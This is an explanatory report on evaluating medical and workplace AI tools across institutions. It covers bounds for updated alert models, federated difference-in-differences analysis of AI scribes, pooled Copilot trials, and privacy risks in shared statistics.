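Trials capture how people respond to a model, but Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional trials cannot accommodate algorithms that keep changing. An old trial is still useful for evaluating a new version, because an analyst can run the new version on the trial patients' stored data and see where the two versions agree.

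*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing the old version's trial results for patients whom both the old and new versions of a model flag as high-risk, and recruiting new patients mainly from those whom only the new version flags. In simulated breast-screening trials, this cut enrollment by 46.6%.

The saving depends on how often the versions agree. Nercessian and colleagues took the 5% of patients a newer model ranked as most at risk and counted how many were also in an older model's top 5%. The overlap ranged from 2.5% to 64.8% across pairs of models. It was 46.6% for two models that one team had trained to predict breast cancer from mammograms. The 2.5% came from comparing one of those two models with another that predicted breast density, and it is below the 5% expected by chance. A product may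 therefore flag very different patients after an update, especially if the developer has changed what the model predicts.

Reusing results in this way assumes that a flagged patient gets the same care whichever version raised the flag. It also requires the two trials to have similar patients, outcome definitions and clinician compliance, all of which can differ between hospitals.

### Bounds that allow for trust

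Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, drop the assumption that an alert has the same effect whichever model raises it. They assume instead that:

- Outcomes depend on the patient, the model's output and the model's overall performance, expressed as one number such as accuracy. Performance matters because clinicians trust better models more.
- For a given patient and a given output, better performance never leads to a worse outcome.
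- One output is neutral, such as raising no alert, and clinicians then act as if there were no model. This makes the trial's control group usable.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

The analyst runs the new model on every patient in the trial. If it raises no alert for a patient, the expected outcome is the average among similar patients who got no alert, in any arm. If it raises an alert, and a trialed model with the same performance also alerted for similar patients, the expected outcome is the average among those patients. If the trialed model that alerted performs worse than the new one, that average is a lower limit, and if it performs better, the average is an upper limit. If no trialed model alerted for similar patients, the limits are the minimum and maximum possible outcomes. Averaging over all patients gives bounds on the new model's average outcome, and Chen and Oberst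 prove that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

Their simulation has four equally large groups of patients. The sickest group has a 90% chance of developing the disease, but an alert raises its survival by only about 10 percentage points, because clinicians are already watching these patients. In the other groups an alert adds 50 points or a little more. The simulation's settings imply these figures, before any sampling error:

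| Model | Groups it alerts for | Accuracy | Survival | Bounds on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 32.5% | 30.0% | In the trial |
| Trialed model 1 | Second-sickest | 42.5% | 43.6% | In the trial |
| Trialed model 2 | Two healthiest | 37.5% | 56.9% | In the trial |
| New model 1 | All but the sickest | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New model 2 | Two sickest | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

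The bounds show, without a new trial, that the most accurate model is a poor choice. The lower bound on survival under new model 1 is higher than the survival rate of every trialed model and the upper bound for new model 2. Chen and Oberst chose settings that satisfy their own assumptions and gave alerts a very large benefit, so the example shows that accuracy can mislead, but not how often.

The upper limits will often be loose because a new version usually outperforms every version in the trial, so the data don't limit how much good its alerts could do. The method is better at showing that an update is at least as good as its predecessor than at measuring the improvement.

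A trial of two or more models with different performance can show that some of these assumptions are false. If patients for whom both models gave the same output had worse outcomes under the better model, the second assumption is false. If patients for whom neither model alerted had different outcomes under the two models, the neutral-output assumption is false. That could easily happen, because a clinician who trusts a model may not look again at a patient when it does not alert. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in one trial.

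### Adding whether the model was right

The assumption that better performance never hurts is doubtful when the model is wrong, since a false alarm that users trust can lead to unnecessary treatment. Zhang and colleagues replace this assumption with two others. The first, *counterfactual correctness*, is that a patient's outcome after a correct prediction is at least as good as it would be after an incorrect one. The second is that better performance improves outcomes when the prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. They measure performance separately for different kinds of patients, because users learn where a model is reliable.

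This narrows the bounds most where the new model alerts for patients whom no trialed model flagged. For these patients, a correct alert makes the outcome no worse than it was without an alert, and a false alarm makes it no better.

The method requires the correct answer for every patient, and the prediction must not change that answer. Detecting fractures on X-rays meets the second requirement because the software's report does not affect whether the bone was broken when the image was taken. Predicting sepsis may not, because a warning can lead to early antibiotics that prevent it.

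Zhang and colleagues tested the method with data from an experiment by Imai and colleagues (2023), in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. Zhang and colleagues kept the real defendants' characteristics and scores but simulated the judges' decisions and whether defendants came to court. The outcome runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when defendants come to court and lower when judges set bail.

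| New model | Data available | Width of Chen and Oberst's bounds | Zhang and colleagues' bounds | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, many more alerts | Trial of an older model | 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| New score | Trial of an older model | 0.36 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Few alerts | Records from before any AI | 0.28 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Many alerts | Records from before any AI | 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
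| Few alerts, some correct answers missing | Records from before any AI | 0.28 | 0.59 to 0.79 | 0.70 |

Zhang and colleagues' bounds were narrower every time and always contained the true value, even in the last row, where one of the method's requirements is not met. The bounds were widest for the models that alerted most. In the first row, the new model alerted for 80% of defendants and the older one for 28%.

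The bounds are still too wide to choose reliably between versions. The narrowest range is 0.12 wide, while the five true values lie within 0.04 of one another. The simulated judges also followed a formula that made them respond more to more precise models, so the results are not evidence of how real judges behave.

### Sites that run different versions

Both methods start from a single set of trial records, but Chen and Oberst's bounds are averages of one number per record, so sites could compute them without sharing records. Suppose hospital 1 has randomized patients between version A of an alert and no alert, hospital 2 has done the same with version B, and both want to know what version C would do. The calculation would need three things from each site:

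1. **Outputs of every version.** Each hospital runs A, B and C on its stored patient data, including versions it never used, to find out which of them would have alerted for each patient. The vendor has to supply the old versions, and the hospital must have kept the inputs.
2. **Performance.** Each hospital counts every version's correct alerts, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences. The coordinator uses the totals to rank the versions.
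3. **Outcomes.** Each hospital sorts its patients by which versions would have alerted and which arm of the trial they were in, and reports the number of patients and deaths in each cell, along with the odds of treatment.

Three versions make eight combinations of alerts. With two arms at each hospital, the coordinator receives at most 64 counts of patients and deaths for the third item. These counts and the odds of treatment are enough to calculate the bounds and their standard errors. Zhang and colleagues' method would need each cell split again by the correct answer, and by any groups of patients in which the versions perform differently. It normally fits a model of outcomes to individual characteristics, so using averages for whole cells would give wider bounds. The extra splits also leave some cells with only a few patients, which makes them risky to release.

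The invented figures below show what hospital 1 could learn if C outperforms both older versions.

| Patients at hospital 1 | Share of patients | Deaths without an alert | Deaths with an older version's alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| C does not alert | 90% | 1% | Not needed |
| C and A alert | 5% | 20% | 16% (hospital 1) |
| C and B alert, A does not | 3% | 10% | 8% (hospital 2) |
| Only C alerts | 2% | 5% | Never observed |

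Without any alerts, 2.3% of hospital 1's patients die. Under Chen and Oberst's assumptions, the hospital's own records put the death rate with C between 0.9% and 6.7%. Hospital 2's figure for B lowers the upper limit to 3.9%, which is still too high to show that C is better than having no alerts. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 2% of patients whom only C flags, because the worst case counts all of them as deaths.

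Chen and Oberst mention that an analyst could also assume that alerts do no harm. The upper limit then falls to 2.04%, below the 2.3% without alerts. Without hospital 2's data, the limit would be 2.10%, so nearly all the gain comes from the assumption. Knowing which alerts were correct would not make the assumption unnecessary. If a model outperforms every trialed one, Zhang and colleagues' assumptions allow for the possibility that every patient who gets a false alarm from it dies. So if C's false alarms covered 4% of patients, the upper limit on deaths would be above 4%.

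Using hospital 2's 8% also assumes no outcome shift between the hospitals. If hospital 2's patients are healthier in ways nobody recorded, the figure is too low for hospital 1. Carrying over B's proportional reduction in deaths, as in section 3, would assume only a stable effect.

The ranking of versions may not hold at every hospital either. Clinicians' trust presumably depends on how the model performs at their own hospital, and the Epic model's accuracy differed between hospitals. If C beats A in the combined counts but does worse at hospital 1, clinicians there might give its alerts less attention than they gave A's, and the 16% death rate would no longer be a valid upper limit for patients whom both versions flag. The coordinator should therefore check the ranking at each hospital, using the counts each has already sent.

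## Measured effects of AI tools used at several institutions

A few studies have measured the effects of an AI tool at several institutions. The studies below concern AI tools unless the text names another field, and the scribe figures are real measurements unless marked as invented.

### AI scribes at five health systems

Rotenstein and colleagues, whose study of five US academic health systems came up in section 1, followed 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 started using an AI scribe. According to Pennic (2026), in *JAMA Study*, the systems were Mass General Brigham, Emory Healthcare, UCSF, Yale New Haven Health and UC Davis, and they used products from three vendors. They introduced the scribes between June 2023 and August 2025, according to Becker's *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?*

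The researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in adopters' outcomes with the change in other clinicians' outcomes over the same months. If adopters' time on notes falls from 160 minutes to 142 while everyone else's falls from 150 to 148, the estimated saving is 18 − 2 = 16 minutes. Comparing changes removes the effect of different starting levels, so the fast writers of section 1 would no longer distort the estimate.

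| Outcome | Change associated with the scribe |
|---|---|
| Documentation time per 8 scheduled hours | 16.0 minutes less (10%) |
| Total time in the record software per 8 scheduled hours | 13.4 minutes less (3%) |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more (1.7%) |
| Revenue per clinician per month | $167 more |
| Time in the record software outside working hours | No significant change |

Documentation time fell by more than total time in the health record, so clinicians may have used a little of the saved time for other tasks in the software. Rotenstein has suggested that those tasks were messages and chart review.

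The savings were larger in some groups. Healthcare Dive reported that primary care clinicians spent 25 fewer minutes in the record software and nearly 27 fewer on documentation. The figures were 21 and 27 minutes for clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32% of adopters used it that often, and that their reductions were twice as large for total time and three times as large for documentation, which implies that other adopters saved only about 10 and 9 minutes.

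Clinicians chose how often to use the scribe, and those who found that it worked well for their kind of visit had the most reason to keep using it. That choice probably explains part of the gap in savings between frequent and occasional users, so a hospital might not triple its savings by getting everyone to use the scribe more.

### Who signed up

Adoption was opt-in at four of the five systems. Difference-in-differences is still valid with volunteers if, without the scribe, their note time would have changed by the same amount as other clinicians', an assumption called *parallel trends*. This assumption fails if clinicians sign up because their workload has just got worse.

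Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a clinician normally spends 150 minutes a day on notes, spends 180 for three months, signs up for the scribe, and then returns to 150 for unrelated reasons. If the baseline is those three months, the method would wrongly show a 30-minute saving. If the baseline is the whole preceding year, the average is 157.5 minutes and the error falls to 7.5. A longer baseline reduces the error but can't eliminate it.

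The systems also volunteered. Rotenstein and colleagues chose them partly for "willingness and capability to pool data", so their savings may be larger than average, as savings were at Opower's early sites.

Still, this study has a concurrent comparison group, which much of the earlier evidence on scribes lacked. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six evaluations, most of which compared clinicians only with their own earlier work. Ekstrom contrasts the modest five-system result with initial reports of substantial savings, such as Kaiser Permanente's, in which more than 7,000 physicians reportedly saved nearly 16,000 hours over ten weeks. That is about 14 minutes per physician per week, whereas Rotenstein and colleagues found savings of 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours. Some of the Kaiser physicians may hardly have used the scribe, and the two studies may count savings differently,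 but Kaiser's large total is not evidence of a larger effect per physician.

Ekstrom also cites a meta-analysis in which 14 studies gave a pooled reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations (95% interval 0.49 to 0.93). The studies varied considerably and were generally of low quality. The interval describes the average effect, so a hospital buying a scribe could expect a much wider range of results.

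### The same regression without moving the records

The five systems pooled their records, but they could have got the same estimate without doing so. A difference-in-differences analysis of this kind uses a regression such as

yᵢₜ = β·Dᵢₜ + μᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is clinician i's note time in month t, and Dᵢₜ is 1 if the clinician has the scribe by then and 0 otherwise. The term μᵢ is the clinician's usual level, γₜ is whatever affected everybody that month, εᵢₜ is noise, and β is the scribe's effect.

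The difficulty is that there are 8,581 different values of μᵢ. Analysts often shrink a large dataset by merging identical rows, but *Large Scale Longitudinal Experiments* (2024) points out that this gives no compression here, since clinician, month and treatment together identify every row. Subtracting averages works instead:

1. For each clinician, the site averages every column over that clinician's months and subtracts the average from each row. The columns are note time, scribe use and an indicator for each month but one. This removes μᵢ, because a constant minus its own average is zero.
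2. The site computes the cross-products of the resulting columns and sends them.
3. The coordinator adds the sites' sums and solves for β and the month effects.

The answer matches the pooled regression exactly, for the reason given in section 2 and in *Linear mixed modelling of federated data* (2024).

An invented example with four clinicians and two months shows the arithmetic. At site 1, one clinician goes from 150 minutes to 130 after getting the scribe, and another goes from 140 to 138 without it. At site 2, one goes from 120 to 108 after getting the scribe, and another goes from 160 to 162 without it. After subtracting each clinician's average, the column marking the second month is −½ in the first month and +½ in the second for everyone. The scribe column has the same values for the clinicians who got the scribe.

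| Sum of products | Site 1 | Site 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe × scribe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scribe × month | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Month × month | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scribe × minutes | −10 | −6 | −16 |
| Month × minutes | −11 | −5 | −16 |

The coordinator solves β + γ = −16 and β + 2γ = −16, which gives γ = 0 and β = −16. Anyone with the original records would get the same result, since the adopters' time fell by 16 minutes on average and the others' did not change. (Sites this small could not safely release such sums.)

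With 27 months of records, there are 26 month columns and one scribe column, so each site sends 405 numbers regardless of how many clinicians it has.

### Standard errors in a second round

One clinician's months resemble one another, so 27 monthly rows carry much less information than 27 separate people would. *Clustered* standard errors allow for this by treating the clinician as the unit. They need one more exchange:

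1. The coordinator sends β and the month effects back to the sites.
2. Each site calculates the prediction error in every row, multiplies it by the row's values of the 27 columns, and adds up the results for each clinician. This gives one list of 27 numbers, sᵢ, per clinician.
3. The site multiplies every pair of entries in sᵢ, adds the products over its clinicians, and sends the total, which has 378 distinct numbers.
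4. The coordinator adds these totals and computes the variance of the estimates:

V = (XᵀX)⁻¹ · (Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ) · (XᵀX)⁻¹

X is the table of columns with each column's average subtracted, so the coordinator already has XᵀX. *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (Chou, 2021) proposes a similar division of labor for experiments on phones, in which each person's device keeps that person's records and does the calculations that link them.

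A single round would also work, because the sum in the middle of the formula is a quadratic function of the coefficients. But each site would have to send up to about 82,000 numbers in advance, and many of them would describe individual clinicians' patterns in far more detail.

The federated and pooled analyses give identical results if no clinician works at two sites. If one does, each site subtracts its own average for that person, so the analysis treats one clinician as two. A few such clinicians among 8,581 would make little difference.

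The coordinator can also check how much the result depends on any one institution by leaving out its sums and solving again. The institutions don't need to send anything new for the estimate, but a new standard error requires repeating the second round of messages.

### Comparisons within a hospital

The regression above has one set of month effects for all the sites, so it partly compares adopters at one hospital with non-adopters at another. Mass General Brigham had 5,392 of the clinicians but only 385 of the adopters, so it supplied about three-quarters of the non-adopters. If a change to its record software had made everyone's notes there take longer from some month, the shared month effect would have picked up much of the increase and made adopters at the other four systems look better than they were.

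Giving each hospital its own month effects prevents this. It also reduces the data exchanged, because each site can remove both the clinician and the month effects itself and then send only two numbers, the sum of the squared scribe column and the sum of the products of that column and the minutes. The coordinator adds up each number across the sites and divides the second total by the first. In the second round, each site returns one number.

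Staggered adoption can also bias the regression's estimate if the time saved grows with practice, because the comparison group for clinicians who start later includes some who already have the scribe. Suppose an early adopter saves 10 minutes in the second month and 20 in the third, while a later adopter starts in the third month and saves 10. Both clinicians' note time falls by 10 minutes between the second and third months, so comparing them suggests that the later adopter gained nothing.

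The usual solution is to compare each group of starters only with clinicians who have not started yet, and then average over the groups. *Federated difference-in-differences with multiple time periods in DataSHIELD* (Huth, Alvarez Garavito and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to data held on separate servers. Sites jointly fit a model of who starts in a given month and a model of how outcomes change among untreated people. Each site then computes every person's contribution to the estimate and shares only the total. In a test with 801 simulated people spread over six servers, again with each person's records on one server, the estimates and their formula-based standard errors matched those from the combined data. Huth and colleagues also used the method to estimate how a malaria program in Mozambique affected schooling.

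The software leaves a site out of any comparison in which the site has too few people, and that would matter for scribes. The 1,809 adopters started over 27 months at five systems, or about 13 per system per month. Some months would fall below a typical minimum, so the result would describe only the systems and months with many starters. Grouping starters by quarter would give about 40 per system per quarter.

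### A hospital with no comparison group

Section 4 described a hospital that switched on the scribe for everyone, leaving no comparison group. *Difference-in-Differences with Unpoolable Data* (Karim, Webb and colleagues, 2024) addresses policies that cover a whole jurisdiction, where the treated people's records and the comparison records are on different servers. Each site estimates its own change over time and that change's standard error, and the analyst subtracts the comparison site's change from the treated site's.

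In section 4's invented example, hospital B averages 60 minutes with the scribe and hospital A averages 90 without it. If B averaged 77 before the switch and A averaged 92, B's time fell by 17 minutes and A's by 2, so the saving is 15 minutes. Karim and colleagues point out that a meta-analysis could not produce this estimate, because neither hospital has its own effect to report.

Without covariates, the method gives the same estimate and standard error as the ordinary method applied to combined records. With covariates, it can do better, because the ordinary method usually forces each covariate to have the same influence at every site. Sites can also code a covariate differently, such as in years of experience at one site and experience bands at another, if both versions capture much the same thing.

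The subtraction removes the effects of anything that affected both hospitals, such as a new national billing rule, but not the effects of anything that happened only at B, such as a staffing change. Comparing several hospitals on each side would therefore be much better.

### Whose 16 minutes?

Mass General Brigham's size and low adoption make the choice of target population important.

| | Mass General Brigham | Other four systems |
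|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5,392 | 3,189 |
| Adopters | 385 | 1,424 |
| Share who adopted | 7% | 45% |
| Share of all clinicians | 63% | 37% |
| Share of all adopters | 21% | 79% |

Suppose that the average saving over adopters is 16 minutes. The two splits below, which divide the savings between Mass General Brigham and the rest, are invented, but both agree with that average.

| Average over | If MGB saves 10 and the others 17.6 | If MGB saves 20 and the others 14.9 |
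|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| The five systems, equally weighted | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| All clinicians | 12.8 | 18.1 |

An executive at Mass General Brigham wants to know whether the effect there is 10 or 20, and the overall estimate of 16 doesn't show which. The regression uses yet another set of weights. With separate month effects, it gives more weight to systems where use varies most. A system where 7% have the scribe has little variation for its size, so it gets less weight than its size would suggest.

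The last row also assumes that non-adopters would have saved as much time as adopters did. If they would save only half as much, the average saving across all 8,581 clinicians would be 9.7 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for adopters. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect on adopters, and the records do not show what the other 79% would gain.

### A coding assistant at three companies

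Randomized evidence pooled across institutions is easier to find for software development. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each randomized who got access, or who got it first. The main outcome was the number of *pull requests* (finished pieces of code submitted for review).

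Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without relying on the randomization, using a difference-in-differences comparison of developers who had adopted the tool and those who had not. The table gives the percentage increase in pull requests, with standard errors in brackets.

| Company | Developers | Trial | Randomized estimate | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | 27.4 (12.9) | 7.6 (2.5) |
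| Accenture | 316 | July to Dec 2023 | 17.9 (18.7) | 52.7 (9.5) |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | Sept to Oct 2023 | 54.0 (42.6) | 1.7 (2.5) |
| Pooled | 4,867 | | 26.1 (10.3) | 6.2 (1.7) |

The pooled figures use inverse-variance weighting. The 95% interval for the randomized estimate runs from about 6% to 46%. This is wide for a study of nearly five thousand people, mainly because uptake was slow.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers who were offered the tool signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but the control group got access soon afterwards. The appendix to Cui and colleagues reports that the effect of the offer over the first 29 weeks was a 3.9% increase, with a standard error of 3.8. Use differed between the groups by only about 18 percentage points on average, so the effect on those who used the tool because of the offer is 3.9/0.18,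 or about 22%. Dividing by 0.18 also raises the standard error to 22. The main analysis gets a smaller standard error by using a longer period and giving more weight to the weeks when use differed most.

The manufacturer has 62% of the developers but gets only 6% of the weight because it gave everyone access within six weeks, which left little time for a comparison. Weighting the companies by number of developers instead would give an increase of 43%, with a standard error of 27 percentage points.

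### Do the companies differ?

The three randomized estimates vary widely, but by less than expected from their standard errors. This is weak evidence that Copilot's effect is similar across the companies. If Copilot raised output by 27% at Microsoft and had no effect at Accenture, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 23% of the time.

The effect on how often developers compiled their code did differ between companies. Developers who used Copilot compiled 23% more often at Microsoft and 92% more often at Accenture, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At Accenture the share of successful compilations also fell by 17%, which may mean that developers there accepted suggestions and compiled to see whether they worked. The pooled estimate is a 38% increase, which describes neither company well.

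Pull requests differ somewhat between the companies. Accenture's developers change clients' live software, so each request goes through several stages of review. They averaged 0.13 requests a week before the trial, compared with 0.86 at Microsoft. Cui and colleagues therefore compare percentage changes. The estimated absolute gain is about 0.24 requests a week at Microsoft and 0.02 at Accenture. An analyst who assumed that the absolute gain, rather than the percentage gain, was stable across companies would have reached a very different conclusion.

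The trials also differed in how they encouraged people to use the tool. Accenture gave training and asked managers to promote it, while Microsoft sent emails. Microsoft's early users may therefore have been people who expected to benefit, which would make the effect on users look larger. Cui and colleagues say that three companies are too few to tell which of these explanations is right. At Microsoft, less experienced developers took up the tool more and gained more from it. The other companies supplied no data on experience, so a coordinator could not adjust their results for it.

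Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Nobody had logged the control group's use of Copilot for the first several months. With a conservative guess at that use, the trial's estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including the trial lowers the pooled increase from 26.1% to 21.3%. Cui and colleagues had good reason to leave it out, but a federation whose members can quietly drop failed trials would probably overstate a tool's benefits.

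### Randomized and unrandomized answers

The difference-in-differences results are a reason for caution about the scribe study, which had a similar design. The pooled difference-in-differences estimate is an increase of 6.2%, compared with 26.1% from the randomized comparison. Its standard error is only a sixth as large, so it looks far more reliable. But the three companies' estimates range from 1.7% to 52.7%, and if the true effect were the same everywhere, chance would produce a spread that wide only about once in a million times. Inverse-variance weighting does not account for this disagreement, so it still gives the average a small standard error.

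The randomized column estimates the effect on developers who took up Copilot because of the offer, while the other column estimates it for everyone who took it up, so some of the gap could be a real difference between those groups. Part of it could also come from failed parallel trends, for instance if people try a new tool just before a busy project. The gap runs in opposite directions at Microsoft and Accenture, so there is no general correction to apply to the scribe study's 16 minutes, which may be too high or too low. A randomized trial at even one of the five systems would help to show which.

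These trials tested the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which completed lines of code. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the earlier experiments on AI and knowledge work, including these, as tests of first-generation tools. Programs such as Claude Code now carry out whole programming tasks. The 26% figure is therefore a poor estimate of current tools' effects, although the lessons about pooling don't depend on the version.

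### Office software across many firms

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a larger experiment that Microsoft later ran with firms in many industries. Copilot adds generative AI to Word, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. The researchers estimated the effect of having access and the effect on workers who routinely used the tool each week. For the second estimate, they compared these workers with similar workers in the experiment who were not given access.

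Workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster, so they did not save time by ignoring messages. Most workers could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT, so the experiment measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had. That amount will differ at a firm that blocks other tools. Microsoft sells this product and GitHub Copilot, and its researchers took part in both studies.

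### The methods for differing sites have not reached AI tools

No published study appears to have applied FACE, ECO-ATE or a similar estimator that allows for differences between sites to an AI tool in use. Li and Duan and the other researchers in section 5 tested their estimators on medical treatments. The multi-site studies of AI tools have either put the records in one place, as the five health systems did, or averaged the companies' estimates, weighted by precision, as Cui and colleagues did.

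Most of the estimators are hard to apply to these data because they require one row per person, with one treatment and one outcome, whereas clinicians have monthly records and start at different times. An analyst could solve this by using each clinician's change in note time as the outcome. A harder problem is that the systems bought three different products. If the target site uses one scribe and the source site another, the difference between the products becomes part of the outcome shift, and it affects only the users. ECO-ATE needs extra parameters to handle this kind of shift and loses some precision.

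Pooling might add little to the precision of Mass General Brigham's estimate of its own time savings. Suppose the change in note time has a standard deviation of 60 minutes among similar clinicians. Mass General Brigham's 385 adopters and 5,007 non-adopters would then give a standard error of about 3.2 minutes. Adding the other four hospital systems would reduce this to 1.8 minutes if all five had the same true saving. But if savings varied between systems with a standard deviation of about 5 minutes, proportionally as much as the effects of Opower's letters did, adding the other four would reduce it only to 2.8 minutes. Mass General Brigham could also reach 2.8 minutes by giving the scribe to about 120 more of its own clinicians.

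## Privacy: what shared statistics reveal and what sites may release

A recipient can sometimes trace the sums that sites share in a federated analysis back to one person. Hospitals therefore limit what they release, which makes estimates noisier and sometimes biased. The scribe and alert examples are again invented. The measured results come from medical, genetic and census data, and none concerns an AI tool.

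### Subtracting one count from another

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to screen patients for opioid misuse. The hospital tells a coordinator how many patients the tool screened and how many it flagged. Later, the hospital answers a second request for the same two counts, limited to patients under 90.

| | Patients screened | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First release: all ages | 412 | 23 |
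| Second release: under 90 | 411 | 22 |
| Difference: 90 or over | 1 | 1 |

Although neither release contains a small number, together they show that the tool flagged the only patient aged 90 or over. A neighbor who knows that this person was a patient there would learn this private fact.

Averages can also reveal one person's data. Suppose a hospital reports that its 60 scribe users average 82 minutes a day on notes, then corrects the figure to 81 after removing one ineligible clinician. Anyone who sees both averages can calculate that the removed clinician spent 60 × 82 − 59 × 81 = 141 minutes a day on notes. Federations often produce such pairs because analysts change eligibility rules and rerun the numbers every month.

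### What researchers have recovered from aggregates

*Membership inference* means working out whether a known person's record is in a dataset. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) detected individuals who had each contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. Their finding meant that if a medical study had published how common each gene variant was among its patients, somebody who already had a person's genotype might be able to tell that the person was one of those patients, and so had the disease. According to *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to the frequencies. Later work found that correlations between gene variants can make the test give wrong results, so the original risk was probably overstated.

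Rebuilding whole records from published statistics is hard, but the US Census Bureau's tables made it possible. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) used about 16 statistics per resident, 5 billion of the 150 billion published from that census. It recreated the confidential records with at least 95% accuracy on the characteristics in the Bureau's most local tables. The number of people this exposes is disputed. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) points out that the rebuilt records covered only age, sex, race and ethnicity. The names came from a commercial database, so the claim that as many as 179 million people could be identified depends on that database's accuracy.

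A hospital sends far fewer numbers than a census. In section 2's regression, each site sends 91 sums, or about one for every 20 clinicians at a hospital with 1,800. That low ratio helps protect privacy but does not guarantee it. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) tested an attack on releases of US census data that contained fewer statistics than people. The attack tried to infer one sensitive characteristic of a person whose other characteristics the attacker already knew. It had a true positive rate of 14% at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. A clinic with 60 clinicians would send the same 91 sums, more than one per clinician.

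The risk is greater when an outside analyst can keep sending new requests. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) found in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* that an analyst who can request means and covariances can rebuild protected data. They tested this on synthetic records in DataSHIELD, the software behind section 8's federated difference-in-differences analysis, and recovered 250 body mass index values almost exactly. The software's minimum sample sizes did not prevent this, and neither did random noise, which averaged out when they repeated the requests. A hospital is safer if it agrees to a fixed list of statistics and releases them once.

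### Minimum cell sizes

The most common protection is a ban on publishing small counts. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, forbids researchers who use its data to publish any count from 1 to 10. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains that zeros are allowed and that the ban also covers any figure from which a reader could derive a count of 1 to 10. For example, publishing "4%" for a group of 200 breaks the rule because it reveals a count of eight. Hiding a single small count in a column also breaks the rule if the other counts and the total are published, because a reader can find the hidden count by subtraction. In one of ResDAC's examples, subtracting the four visible age groups from the total of 2,690 patients shows that the hidden group had six. The researcher must then hide a second count or merge two groups.

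For groups smaller than 50, CMS's *CCW VRDC Data Output Review Do's and Don'ts* (2023) bars researchers from exporting percentiles, minimums, maximums or the median, which is often one person's actual value.

Suppression thresholds differ between agencies. CDC's *Suppression of Rates and Counts* sets the threshold at 16 for US cancer statistics, while Hungary's statistical office hides only ones and twos in its data on infant deaths. The Hungarian suppression was not always sufficient. *Temporal Trends, Seasonality, and Regional Inequalities in Perinatal Mortality in Hungary, 2000–2023* describes how researchers, for legitimate reasons, recalculated some of the hidden counts from published totals.

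The CMS rule covers CMS data, so a hospital analysing its own records could choose whether to follow it. If it did, it might be unable to share its cross-product matrix. The cross-product of two yes-or-no columns is a count, such as the number of residents who have the scribe. If that count were seven, the hospital could not release the matrix, and the coordinator could not run the regression. Merging residents with other doctors would make the count large enough to release but hide any difference between the two groups in how much time the scribe saves.

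Small cells also make it harder to share how often characteristics occur together, which was section 4's remedy for hospitals with the same averages but different staff. *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies* notes that some sites may resist sharing this information. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, a hospital with 1,800 clinicians would average fewer than two clinicians per possible combination.

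### What suppression does to an estimate

Suppression removes low counts and keeps high ones, so the counts that remain are too high on average. Suppose many small hospitals test an AI alert, each with 200 patients in each group. The true death rate is 5% without the alert and 4% with it, and each hospital hides any death count from 1 to 10.

| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
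| True death rate | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Hospitals that can report their count | 42% | 18% |
| Average death rate among those that report | 6.5% | 6.1% |

A coordinator who averages the reported figures finds a reduction of about 0.3 percentage points, a third of the true reduction. Adding more hospitals would not correct this, because each would still report only when its count was high by chance.

The coordinator could substitute assumed values for the hidden counts. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* tests its trends this way, setting hidden counts to 1, then 5, then 9. In the example, these values give reductions of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. The second is correct, but the coordinator could not know that.

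Analysts can also replace a hidden count with the number expected from a wider average. Quick (2019), in *Estimating County-Level Mortality Rates Using Highly Censored Data From CDC WONDER*, tested this on heart disease deaths in US counties in 1980, when every count was public. Nearly half of the more than 18,000 counts were below 10. Substituting statewide averages produced death rates that were too high in many rural counties of the upper Midwest. Quick warns that the results can be both biased and too precise, because the analysis treats guesses as data. A statistical model that treats each hidden count as an unknown between 1 and the threshold gives more realistic intervals.

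### Secure aggregation

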